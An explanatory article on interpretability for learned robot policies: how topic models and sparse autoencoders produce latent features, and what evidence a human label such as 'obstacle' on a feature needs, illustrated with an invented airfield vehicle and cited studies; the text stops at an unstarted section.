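# Giving human names to a robot's learned features, and when those names lack evidence

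## What a label on a learned feature claims

Many robots now learn to act from camera images instead of following hand-written rules. During training, such a robot forms internal quantities that nobody defined. One might rise when the image contains a long grey surface, another when it contains a mixture of edges and colours that has no everyday name. To explain the robot to other people, researchers look for quantities that seem to follow something recognisable, give them names such as "runway" or "obstacle", and use the names in sentences such as "the robot braked because of an obstacle". This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models.

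People want names for a robot's learned features so that they can understand what it has learned and why it fails. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what the person beside it thinks it has learned. Someone who teaches a robot arm to assemble a chair does not know whether it has learned to insert the legs or will break them. Watching the robot closes only part of that gap. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the robot's control system misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too early. Naming the system's internal quantities could show which error occurred, if the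 names are correct.

### An airfield vehicle with eight topics

In an invented example, a driverless vehicle carries equipment around an airfield, guided by a forward-facing camera. Its software analyzed a large set of unlabeled airfield images and sorted the visual patterns in them into eight groups, each made up of patterns that tend to appear together. For every new image, it computes eight numbers, one for each group. An engineer looks at some sample images for which number 3 is high, sees tarmac and painted stripes, and labels that number "runway". The samples for number 5 show baggage carts, cones and a parked truck, so the engineer labels it "obstacle".

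Each of the eight numbers is a *latent feature*, a quantity that a model learned from data without anyone specifying what it should stand for. These features are also *topics* because they come from a topic model. A feature *fires* on an image when its activity exceeds a stated threshold. A *concept* is a human-readable statement that can be true or false of a scene or a robot, such as "an obstacle is ahead", and a *label* is the concept word someone attaches to a latent feature. The *policy* is the learned system that turns what the robot senses into actions. Here it takes the eight topic values and the vehicle's speed and outputs steering and braking commands. An *explanation rule* is a statement that uses labelled features to give a reason for an action, such as "it braked because of an obstacle".

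Labeling topic 5 "obstacle" changes only what people believe about the vehicle, which brakes exactly as it did before.

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera on the right wing. A team at Boeing supplied it for the case study in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), and Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) reports rules that tie TaxiNet's internal values to names such as "Center-line: present" and "Shadow: absent". On test images, the rule for a present centre line caught every image that had one, but the rule for an absent centre line caught 12% of the images that lacked one. Someone who saw only the names would probably assume that the two rules worked equally well.

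### Three claims behind one word

A colleague who reads "topic 5: obstacle" in the engineer's notes could take it to mean any of these:

- **The firing claim.** Topic 5 fires when an obstacle is ahead, and seldom otherwise.
- **The acting claim.** The policy acts through topic 5, so a change in topic 5 changes what the vehicle does.
- **The prediction claim.** A person who hears the word "obstacle" will correctly predict the vehicle's behaviour in new situations.

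So far the engineer has only looked at some pictures, which give a little evidence for the firing claim and none for the other two.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a learned concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept occur, and removing or manipulating it must eliminate or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. In Freiesleben's example, a unit represents addition if it is active each time the network adds and removing it leaves the network unable to solve ordinary addition problems.

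On the airfield, one of these two conditions can easily hold without the other. Suppose topic 5 fires on every obstacle and on nothing else, but in training the policy learned to brake on a different topic, one that fires on dark patches on the ground. Obstacles cast shadows, so on every sunny day topic 5 fires, the vehicle brakes, and "it braked because of an obstacle" fits the log. On an overcast day the shadows disappear, and the vehicle drives on even though topic 5 still fires. Freiesleben mentions a real failure of this kind, in which a network can learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Examining the sample images for topic 5 would not reveal the problem, because topic 5 does fire on obstacles, as its label suggests.

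Testing whether a feature affects a robot's behaviour requires an *intervention*, which means changing the feature's activity while the robot runs. Ahmed and colleagues state that matching a feature to a concept shows only that the feature is on when the concept is true. For concepts about the robot's next action, they therefore add *clamping*, which fixes the feature's activity at a set value. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, make the same point about language models. There, a second model usually writes the labels from the texts on which a feature is active, so the labels carry no information about the feature's influence on behaviour. When they intervened on such features in the language model Llama 3.1, the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context.

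A claim that the policy acts through topic 5 should also specify the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion, on which a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses the information to perform a given task. The paper objects that this makes representation relative to the task, so statements about it become less general. That is a fair objection to a theory of representation, but the narrower statement is more useful for the airfield vehicle, because the policy might use topic 5 to brake but not to steer, and the label "obstacle" doesn't show this.

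Suppose topic 3 fires whenever a runway is in view, and raising it changes how the vehicle drives. A ground worker who hears that the vehicle "recognises runways" expects it to stop at the edge, because airfield workers know not to enter a runway without clearance. But the training drives were inspection runs along the runways, and the policy speeds up when topic 3 is high. The engineer's label has passed the tests for both firing and acting, but the worker's prediction is still badly wrong because it relies on a rule from airfield practice that was not in the training.

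A label can also cover more kinds of object than the images behind it showed. Topic 5 may fire on every cart, cone and truck on the airfield, and the policy may use it to brake each time. But "obstacle" ordinarily also includes a fuel hose lying flat on the ground and a colleague crouching to pick something up. If the images contained neither, the claim that Topic 5 fires on obstacles is sound only for the kinds of object that somebody checked, and someone who hears the label can't tell which kinds those were.

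Ahmed and colleagues studied π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* (a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions). One of its features was named "+x", for a coming movement in the positive direction along one axis. When the researchers clamped this feature to a high value, the share of steps along +x fell from 0.36 to 0.06. When they clamped random features instead, the share was 0.48. So the policy does act through the feature along the named axis, but the arm moves in the opposite direction. The researchers deny that the name is an error. They attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, because they saw the same reversal with every direction in the model's activations that they found to predict the same decision. They argue that the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts.

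That defence works for someone who only reads the feature, since the arm does tend to move along +x when it fires, but not for an operator who turns the feature up to push the arm towards +x. The reversal is also not universal. On OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, clamping drove the arm the named way for twelve of fourteen motion concepts. Whether "+x" is a good label for the feature in π0.5 therefore depends on how someone intends to use it, so the prediction claim needs its own test.

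*Simulatability* measures how well someone who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates two versions of the task. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and the explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. *ConSim* (2025) scores concept-based explanations by how often the reader correctly predicts the model's output on new samples. A counterfactual test would expose the shadow problem. A worker who sees a sunny scene, the braking and the explanation "obstacle" will predict that the vehicle also brakes in the same scene under cloud, even though the shadow that triggered the braking is gone.

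In such tests, a person asked whether the vehicle will stop for a fuel hose may consult their own idea of an obstacle, and everyday words in the label make this more likely. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), where the "robot" was a language model, participants received lengthy instructions to guess the robot's answer rather than give their own opinion. They also guessed once without the explanation and once with it. That comparison matters because a person who knows how careful drivers behave could predict the vehicle correctly most of the time without the label.

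Evidence for the acting claim does not establish the firing claim, so the three claims are not successive steps. If topic 5 fires on puddles as well as on carts, and the vehicle brakes for both, the policy acts through topic 5, but "obstacle" is still the wrong word. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a finer division with six levels. The lowest is that a feature is statistically encoded in the model's activity, and the highest is that an account of the features predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. The paper treats the levels as different commitments about evidence and does not assume that each implies the next.

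People often shift from one claim to another by changing the verb. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a codebook that sorts the wording of research papers by the evidence it requires. "Feature X activates on" describes an observation, while "encodes", "represents" and "controls" are claims about a mechanism. Under the codebook, researchers who have only steered a model overstate their result if they write that they control a concept. A bare label such as "Topic 5: obstacle" is harder to check because it has no verb, so each reader has to infer what is being claimed.

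### McDermott and the program called UNDERSTAND

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, ridiculed several habits of AI researchers, including naming parts of a program after what their author hoped they did. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and, according to Ireson-Paine's summary of the essay, admitted to sharing the habits it ridiculed. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, reprints the central passage, which argues that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question until someone shows otherwise, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether its author could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

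The argument is that a descriptive name can hide the need for evidence. A listener will ask for evidence that "G0034 implements part of understanding", but "UNDERSTAND implements part of understanding" sounds true by definition. In the airfield case, "topic 5 fires when an obstacle is ahead" is something to check, while "the obstacle topic fires when an obstacle is ahead" hardly seems to need checking.

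Unlike McDermott's programs, learned features start with meaningless names like his G0034, which ought to help. The software produced the name "topic 5", and a person had to choose to replace it. But a descriptive label on a learned feature also has less to support it. McDermott's researcher wrote the loop and intended it to do something, whereas nobody wrote topic 5, so no programmer's intention can support its label when evidence is lacking.

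An engineer who looks at images before naming a feature has some evidence for the name, but a name can fit its evidence well without identifying a meaningful concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how this happens when a language model names clusters of text. Tags may be clustered by their wording rather than their meaning. The cluster still gets a confident, plausible name, and a second language model given the same evidence may rate the name as coherent, even though no person could arrive at the underlying concept or recognise it. The second model's rating adds little because it rests on the same evidence as the name.

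Mitchell considers the defence that such words are only shorthand and that experts know what they mean by them. She answers that the shorthand misleads the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. The defence has some force inside a laboratory, where few people could discuss eight numbered topics for long without nicknames. It is much weaker when a nickname appears in an explanation rule for a ground worker who never learned that it was a nickname.

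### Where the word gets its meaning

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) raises a more general form of this problem. It asks how the symbols in a formal system could have a meaning of their own, one that is not "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. Harnad compares this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each look-up leads only to more symbols, never to the things they are about. Harnad proposed building up from the senses. Learned detectors would pick out whatever reliably separates members of a category from everything else, and the elementary symbols would name those categories.

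By that standard, topic 5 is better grounded than a symbol in a purely symbolic program, because camera images drive its value directly. But the images are connected only to the topic, not to the word "obstacle", which the engineer supplied and the policy never uses. Harnad held that even the category names attached to detectors are an inert taxonomy until a system can combine them into propositions.

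Harnad points out that anyone can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", even though nothing in the device explicitly represents that rule. Similarly, an explanation rule such as "it brakes for obstacles" may fit everything the vehicle has done so far without corresponding to anything inside it.

Some roboticists have used human labels during training instead of naming features afterwards. In *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration*, Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2018) used a human demonstrator's labels to train a network so that one latent dimension had to predict colour, another shape, and so on. They did this because the factors that best account for visual variation in a set of images may not be the ones a task requires. The airfield topics were learned without such labels, so a close match between any of them and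 an English word would be luck, and there may be no match at all. Freiesleben counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, and concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

### Why robots raise the stakes

When a researcher mislabels a feature in a language model, the likely result is a wrong sentence in a paper, but a mislabelled feature in a vehicle can lead someone to stand in the vehicle's path. Ground crew work within reach of the vehicle, and someone who has heard that it brakes for obstacles will rely on that when deciding where to stand.

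CBS News reported on an experiment with a simulated fire in which all the volunteers followed a robot's directions, however well or badly it had performed earlier. Alan Wagner, one of the engineers behind the experiment, said people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do. Giving a learned feature a label such as "obstacle" encourages that belief.

The effect also appears outside emergencies. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot tells its user to take medication at 4 p.m., while the user remembers 5 p.m. When asked to imagine being the user, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time, so 68% of those who picked one of the two sided with the robot. The videos were scripted and participants took no medication, which probably made the choice easier than it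 would be at home.

In half of the videos, the robot backed up its statement with a detailed explanation and system records. This made no significant difference to whether people followed the robot, but it changed what they thought had gone wrong. Without the explanation, 50% thought the most likely cause lay with the user, such as a faulty memory, and about 5% thought somebody else had altered the robot's information. With the explanation, those figures were 22% and 35%.

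## Extracting features from camera images

The engineer at the airfield received eight numbers per image and then looked for names to fit them. Which names can fit depends partly on the method that computes the numbers. The airfield vehicle used a topic model, which works on the images alone. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second neural network added to one that already controls the robot, and it learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a few active features out of many. Topic models came to robotics earlier, and several research groups now use sparse autoencoders on vision-language-action models.

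### How a topic model sorts image patches

Topic models come from text analysis, where they group words that often appear in the same documents. Images have no words, so the software creates substitutes. It cuts every training image into small patches, describes the colours and edges of each patch with numbers, and clusters similar patches. Each cluster becomes a *visual word*, and each image becomes a list of counts, such as 40 patches of plain grey and 3 with an orange edge. A person supplies descriptions like "orange edge", since the software identifies each cluster only by a number.

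*Latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), a widely used topic model, treats these counts as the outcome of an imagined random process:

1. For each topic, draw a list of probabilities over the visual words.
2. For each image, draw the proportions of the topics, for instance 75% topic 3 and 25% topic 5.
3. For each patch in the image, draw one topic according to those proportions.
4. Draw the patch's visual word from the probabilities of that topic.

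Steps 1 and 2 use Dirichlet distributions, which produce lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The process is useful, even though cameras don't work this way, because software can start from the observed counts and search for the topics and proportions that make them most probable.

Here is a tiny version of the airfield model, with four visual words and two topics:

| Visual word | Topic 3 | Topic 5 | Image with 75% topic 3, 25% topic 5 |
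|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.475 |
| White stripe | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.250 |
| Orange edge | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.1375 |
| Dark rubber | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.1375 |

The last column is a weighted average. For plain grey it is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475. The same numbers also give the probability that a particular patch came from each topic. The probability that a patch comes from topic 3 and is an orange edge is 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375. For topic 5 it is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. An orange edge therefore came from topic 5 with probability 0.10 / (0.0375 + 0.10), or about 73%.

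The model has stored only the four probabilities in topic 5's column. Someone who knows that baggage carts have orange edges and rubber tyres will want to call the topic "obstacle", but orange lamps beside a strip of dark, patched tarmac could produce the same column. Standard LDA also ignores where a patch lies in the image, so a cone in the vehicle's path and an identical cone beside a distant hangar add the same count.

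### Topic models on robots

Robots have used topic models on quite different kinds of "words", and the kind of word affects how easily a person can name the resulting topics. Duckworth, Al-Omari and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation for Unsupervised Activity Analysis on an Autonomous Mobile Robot*, used video that records depth as well as colour. Their software turned each sighting of a person into code words for qualitative facts about space and time, then treated the sighting as a mixture of topics. They report that the topics aligned well with human activities as a person would interpret them, even though the moving robot often saw people only partly. Nobody had specified which activities the model should find, so the match with human categories is an empirical result about those recordings.

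In *Learning Context on a Humanoid Robot using Incremental Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Çelikkanat, Orhan and colleagues had the humanoid robot iCub look at, grasp and shake 60 objects. People had labelled each of the 45 training objects with one of six nouns, such as "cup" or "ball", and with adjectives such as "hard" or "noisy". The words in the topic model were the concepts that the robot detected in a scene, and the topics were contexts. The experiments used a kitchen, a playroom and a workshop as contexts. A topic made mostly of "plate" and "cup" is much easier to name than one made of unnamed patches. Çelikkanat and colleagues also found that learning contexts from such concepts was easier and worked better than learning them from raw sensor features. However, people must supply the concepts beforehand, and the robot must detect them correctly.

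Underwater robots have used learned features without naming them. Girdhar, Giguère and Dudek developed ROST (realtime online spatiotemporal topic modelling), which builds topics from visual words while the robot explores. Unlike standard LDA, it favours the same topic for patches that are close together in space and time, so stretches of similar terrain tend to share a topic. The robot can then steer towards terrain that its current topics describe poorly, even if nobody has labelled any topic "sand" or "coral".

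### How a sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity

The airfield policy takes topic values as input, but most modern policies take the image itself. A vision-language-action model cuts its input into *tokens*, each a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action. Every layer of the network then computes a vector, called an activation, for each token. In OpenVLA, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

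Reading those numbers one at a time rarely helps. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to *superposition*, in which a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities and one quantity spreads over several numbers. A sparse autoencoder is designed to undo this mixing in two steps.

The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b). The matrix W and the offsets b come from training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. After rescaling, this gives one activity aᵢ for each feature, and most of the activities are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum:

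x̂ = c + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ

Each uᵢ is a direction of length one that belongs to feature i, c is a fixed offset, and m is the number of features. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity, and a larger λ leaves fewer features on.

Suppose that an activation has two numbers, x = (1.6, 1.2), and that the autoencoder has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). It can rebuild x perfectly with activities of 1.6 and 1.2 on the first two directions, for a sparsity penalty of 2.8λ, or with an activity of 2 on the third direction alone, for a penalty of 2λ. The loss is therefore lower with the single feature. If many activations lie along (0.8, 0.6), this feature describes them efficiently, but the calculation doesn't depend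 on whether people have a word for what those activations have in common.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used a variant that has no λ term and keeps only the strongest activities, an average of 64 per vector, setting the rest to zero. They looked for features that change at key moments of a task, such as a grasp. Ahmed and colleagues used named features to detect when a robot is about to fail and to describe what changed inside the policy.

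### Choices that decide whether nameable features appear

One decision an engineer makes before training is the number of features, and a poor choice can leave nothing worth naming. With two topics, the airfield model might separate only ground from everything else. With eighty, it might give carts in sunlight and carts in shade a topic each, and neither could accurately be called "obstacle". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the same splitting in language models, where a larger autoencoder may replace one feature with several more specific ones. They also note that a general feature for words that start with L may stay off for "lion" because a narrower "lion" feature activates instead. An "obstacle" feature that similarly stayed off for fuel trucks would still look convincing on almost every sample image.

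Ahmed and colleagues used autoencoders with four times as many features as a layer has numbers. Most tokens are image patches, and the extra features left room to represent the words of the instruction and the coming action. However, an autoencoder may use far fewer features than its stated size. Jin and colleagues gave their OpenVLA autoencoder 32,768 features, but at layer 16 only 3.1% of them, about a thousand, ever fired.

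Sparsity needs tuning too. Each feature may represent only a fragment of something recognisable if hundreds are on at once, but the reconstruction loses detail if very few are on. Ahmed and colleagues tried several values of λ and usually kept the one that left about 50 features on per vector. On their physical robot, no value worked at first because every vector in the policy π0.5 contained the same large offset, which made up 88 to 95% of the vector's length. They had to subtract the average vector before the autoencoder could reach the intended sparsity.

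The choice of layer matters because a network holds different information at different depths. Ahmed and colleagues chose layers near the middle, where the policy represents the scene well. LingBot-VLA has a separate network for generating actions, called its *action expert*. They fitted autoencoders at three layers of that network and reported the one that yielded the most names. This is a sensible way to find nameable features, but the count describes the best of the three layers rather than a typical one. They left out the part of LingBot-VLA that processes images and language because a simple classifier trained on its activations recovered only 7 of 21 concepts, and an autoencoder can't be expected to find a clean feature for a concept that its layer barely contains.

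The action expert of π0.5 produces actions by starting from noise and refining it in several steps. At the last step, 57 to 59% of the variance in its activations was a copy of the action it was about to output. A feature there may match "hand closing" because the nearly finished command is already among the inputs, so the match gives little evidence of how the policy reached the decision.

The engineer must also decide whether to average the image patches. If a cone occupies 4 of 256 patches, it contributes under 2% of the weight in the average, which also no longer shows where the cone was. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector and concluded that most features were memorised, meaning that they fired only on a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate, found many features that worked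 more widely, and argue that the earlier conclusion depended on the method. They also changed the naming procedure, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from averaging. In separate work cited by Jin and colleagues, Grant and colleagues found that processing each token separately was essential for preserving a policy's actions.

### Why the training objective cannot guarantee human concepts

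Good choices make nameable features more likely, but neither LDA nor a sparse autoencoder has a term in its objective for agreement with human words. In the tiny airfield model, for example, different topics can produce the same probabilities. If every image contains at least 10% of each topic, we can replace topic 3 with a blend of 90% topic 3 and 10% topic 5, and topic 5 with the opposite blend. The new topics give plain grey probabilities of 0.55 and 0.15, and orange edges 0.085 and 0.365. If the example image now has 81.25% of the first blend and 18.75% of the second, the probability of plain grey is still 0.475 and that of an orange edge is still 0.1375.

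The same replacement works for every image in the collection, so we cannot tell from the visual words alone which pair of topics is right. LDA's assumptions about typical proportions may favour one pair, but they concern how evenly topics mix, not what "obstacle" means.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They assume that a few independent factors generate each image, for example the distance to an obstacle and the brightness of the day. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one factor changes only one learned feature. They showed that if there are at least two factors z₁, …, z_d, with joint density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), then there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which each output depends on every factor, yet f(z) has the same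 distribution as z.

The proof constructs such a function. Take the two factors and stretch each one separately until it follows a standard bell curve. Plotted against each other, the stretched factors s and t now form a round cloud, and a round cloud keeps its shape when someone rotates or reflects it. So replace them with two mixtures:

s′ = 0.6s − 0.8t  
t′ = −0.8s − 0.6t

Each new value depends on both old ones, but the cloud looks the same as before. Reversing the stretching then gives the scrambled factors the original distribution. Any other pair of nonzero numbers whose squares add up to one works as well as 0.6 and 0.8, so there are infinitely many such functions.

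Two accounts could explain how the airfield images arise. In one, distance and brightness determine the image. In the other, the process starts with the scrambled factors, then unscrambles them to produce the same image. Features that are disentangled under one account are entangled under the other. But any given image has the same probability under both accounts, so a method that receives only images cannot distinguish between them, even with unlimited data.

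The theorem only rules out learning disentangled features without *inductive biases*, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. These biases also have to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues state that learning disentangled features may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally settle on the right solution.

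The theorem does not apply directly to the methods in this section either. It requires independent factors, and LDA's topic proportions are not independent because they must add up to one. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it. Sparsity is also the kind of preference that the theorem shows is necessary. In the two-number example, preferring sparsity singled out one of two descriptions that fitted equally well. Only a comparison with human concepts can show whether the sparsest description is also the one that people would use.

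Locatello and colleagues also studied the problem in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods, six strength settings per method and 50 random starts per setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a poor strength setting scored higher than one with a good setting because of its random start. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. An engineer who has never compared the features with labelled images therefore has no good way of knowing whether they came from a good run.

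### What changes with another random start

Training starts from random numbers determined by a value called the *seed*. If an autoencoder uncovered the one true list of a network's features, changing the seed would hardly change the features it found. Paulo and Belrose tested this on language models by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order but with different seeds. They paired the features of the two autoencoders so that the partners' directions were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions).

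For the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, with an autoencoder of about 131,000 features. Even across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was smaller when autoencoders had more features or more features were active at once, and it grew with longer training. Autoencoders with a λ term like the one above were more stable than those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest activities.

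A feature learned from only one random start can still have a clear meaning. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it picked out the right passages. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder had a quite different description. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a network's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

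The robot results look better. When Ahmed and colleagues fitted autoencoders to OpenVLA from two different starting points, the two runs shared 81 to 83% of their named features, and 73% of those shared features had the same name. So about six in ten named features appeared in both runs under the same name. On the physical robot, a second run recovered 86 to 100% of the features whose names had held up on new recordings, 84 to 91% of them under the same name.

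These percentages are not directly comparable with those for language models. Ahmed and colleagues counted only features that already had a name, while Paulo and Belrose counted all features. Paulo and Belrose also found that features shared by more seeds were easier to describe on average. The robot autoencoders were smaller than the one for Llama and used the more stable λ term. Still, more than a quarter of the shared features on OpenVLA got a different name under the same naming rule.

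Jin and colleagues found less agreement about which features matter most. They trained three autoencoders from different seeds at each of two places, one in OpenVLA and one in π0.5, and ranked the features by how strongly their activity changed at key moments of a task. The overall rankings were similar, but any two autoencoders had at most two of their top five features in common. These differences could not be detected from the quality of the fit. For OpenVLA, all three autoencoders explained between 99.50% and 99.51% of the variance.

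Features with similar directions can also have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner in an autoencoder trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. In the three main settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed, while randomly reshuffled partners never did. The 70% came from a layer of DINOv2 where an autoencoder with twice as many features reached only 41%, which fits the finding that larger autoencoders agree less. Li could not tell whether the passing features keep their names, because too few features could be named using the available object labels.

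For the airfield, running the method again from a second start is an easy check. If a feature much like topic 5 appears again, the engineer has some reason to think that it reflects the images rather than chance in one run. If it doesn't, the label may still describe the existing feature correctly, but the engineer should not present that feature as the vehicle's one concept of an obstacle.

### When the reconstruction looks good and the robot fails

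Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how much of the activations' variance its reconstruction explains. Jin and colleagues tested whether a high share is enough to preserve a robot's performance. While the policy ran in simulation, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and passed it to the rest of the network. If the features had captured everything the policy needed, the robot should have performed about as well as before.

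| OpenVLA layer | Variance explained | Success on the reconstruction (68.0% without it) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 31 | 99.5% | 34.8% |

At layer 16, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never completed a task. The same test hardly affected π0.5, which succeeded in at least 95% of attempts at every layer tested, even though some of its reconstructions explained less variance than those at OpenVLA's later layers.

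Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two policies produce actions. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens and chooses each token from 256 steps on a scale. A small error can make it choose a different step, and these errors build up as the robot moves. Failed attempts usually ended with the arm almost motionless. The camera image then stopped changing, so nothing prompted the policy to move again. π0.5 produces continuous actions, which tolerate small errors better. This explanation fits the results but doesn't identify what the missing thousandth contained.

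Variance measures how much the activations vary, not how much the action depends on each part of them. A large component that is irrelevant to the task can dominate the score, while a small one determines where the gripper goes. Jin and colleagues found a related loss when they trained classifiers on the average activity over a whole attempt to predict whether it had succeeded. On one set of tasks, the classifier scored 0.98 with the original activations and 0.79 with the autoencoder's features, where 0.5 is chance.

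Someone could therefore label every feature at layer 16 correctly and still have an incomplete account of why OpenVLA acts as it does. An individual feature may still follow a real quantity even if the full set leaves something out, so the test does not show that any one feature is meaningless. To keep the part of the activation their autoencoder had missed, Jin and colleagues later changed single features without replacing the whole activation.

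### Tying features to words during training

A designer who already knows which concepts matter can build them into the training. Hristov and colleagues did this with a small autoencoder that compressed each image to four numbers. Their loss had terms for rebuilding the image, keeping the four numbers close to a standard distribution, and predicting the user's labels. A separate classifier predicted each group of labels, such as colour or size, using only the number reserved for that group. The two numbers without labels could encode other information used to rebuild the image, such as an object's position.

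On images of simple coloured shapes, the labelled model scored 0.98 for recognising red and 0.88 for blue, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A version without labels scored 0.37 and 0.05. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Hristov and colleagues had to choose in advance which of the unlabelled model's numbers should represent colour, and nothing in its training made it encode colour in that number. Some of its low scores may only mean that it encoded colour in a different one.

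The model could also answer "unknown". Images unlike any labelled example tended to land between the clusters for known labels, so the model treated values in those gaps as unfamiliar. It scored 0.87 for recognising unknown colours but only 0.64 for unknown sizes. A classifier trained only on labelled images, without the reconstruction term, scored 0.29 for colours and 0.52 for sizes.

Training on labels removes much of the guesswork in naming features, but only for the labelled concepts. When Hristov and colleagues replaced the colour labels with shape labels on the same images, the reserved number encoded shape instead. An airfield model trained this way could reserve a number for "obstacle", and its makers would have a good reason for the name from the start. They would still have to decide whether a fuel hose counts as an obstacle, and provide labelled images of hoses if it does.

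## Proposing a label by looking at images

Unless a designer ties features to words during training, someone has to look at examples of a learned feature and suggest a name for it. The engineer at the airfield quickly looked at a few images for which topic 5 was high and wrote "obstacle". A slower inspection would still only suggest names, but it would give the engineer several to test.

### A procedure for inspecting a feature

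Most inspections start with a feature's *top-activating images*, the images on which it is most active. For topic 5, a careful inspection could go like this:

1. Rank the images by topic 5's value and take the top twenty. Use no more than one from each drive, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.
2. Sort the other images on which topic 5 fires into bands from high to low activity, and draw a few at random from each band.
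3. Hide everything except the pictures, including the vehicle's speed and any earlier label. Mix in some sets of images drawn at random, without telling the viewer which sets they are.
4. Write down several labels that fit, such as "obstacle", "orange edges" and "equipment near a hangar".
5. Have a second person do the same without seeing the first list.
6. Measure how far the two people agree.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled in a similar way in *DECODE*, when they built a tool for checking labels on a language model's features. They sorted the texts on which a feature fired into four bands of activity and took five texts from each.

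Agreement is awkward to measure when people write their own labels, because "obstacle" and "ground equipment" might mean the same thing or not. It is easier to pick one label and have both people mark which images fit it. Suppose they judge 60 images. Both accept 30, both reject 18, and each accepts 6 that the other rejects. They agree on 48 of the 60, or 80%. But each of them accepts 36 images, so two people accepting images at random at that rate would agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that it could have been:

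κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues sorted features into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy", the kappas between them ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, so 0.58 would be unremarkable. Even a high kappa shows only that two people apply a word in the same way, and two engineers at the same airfield could easily share the same wrong idea about topic 5.

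### Reading a feature's activity alongside video

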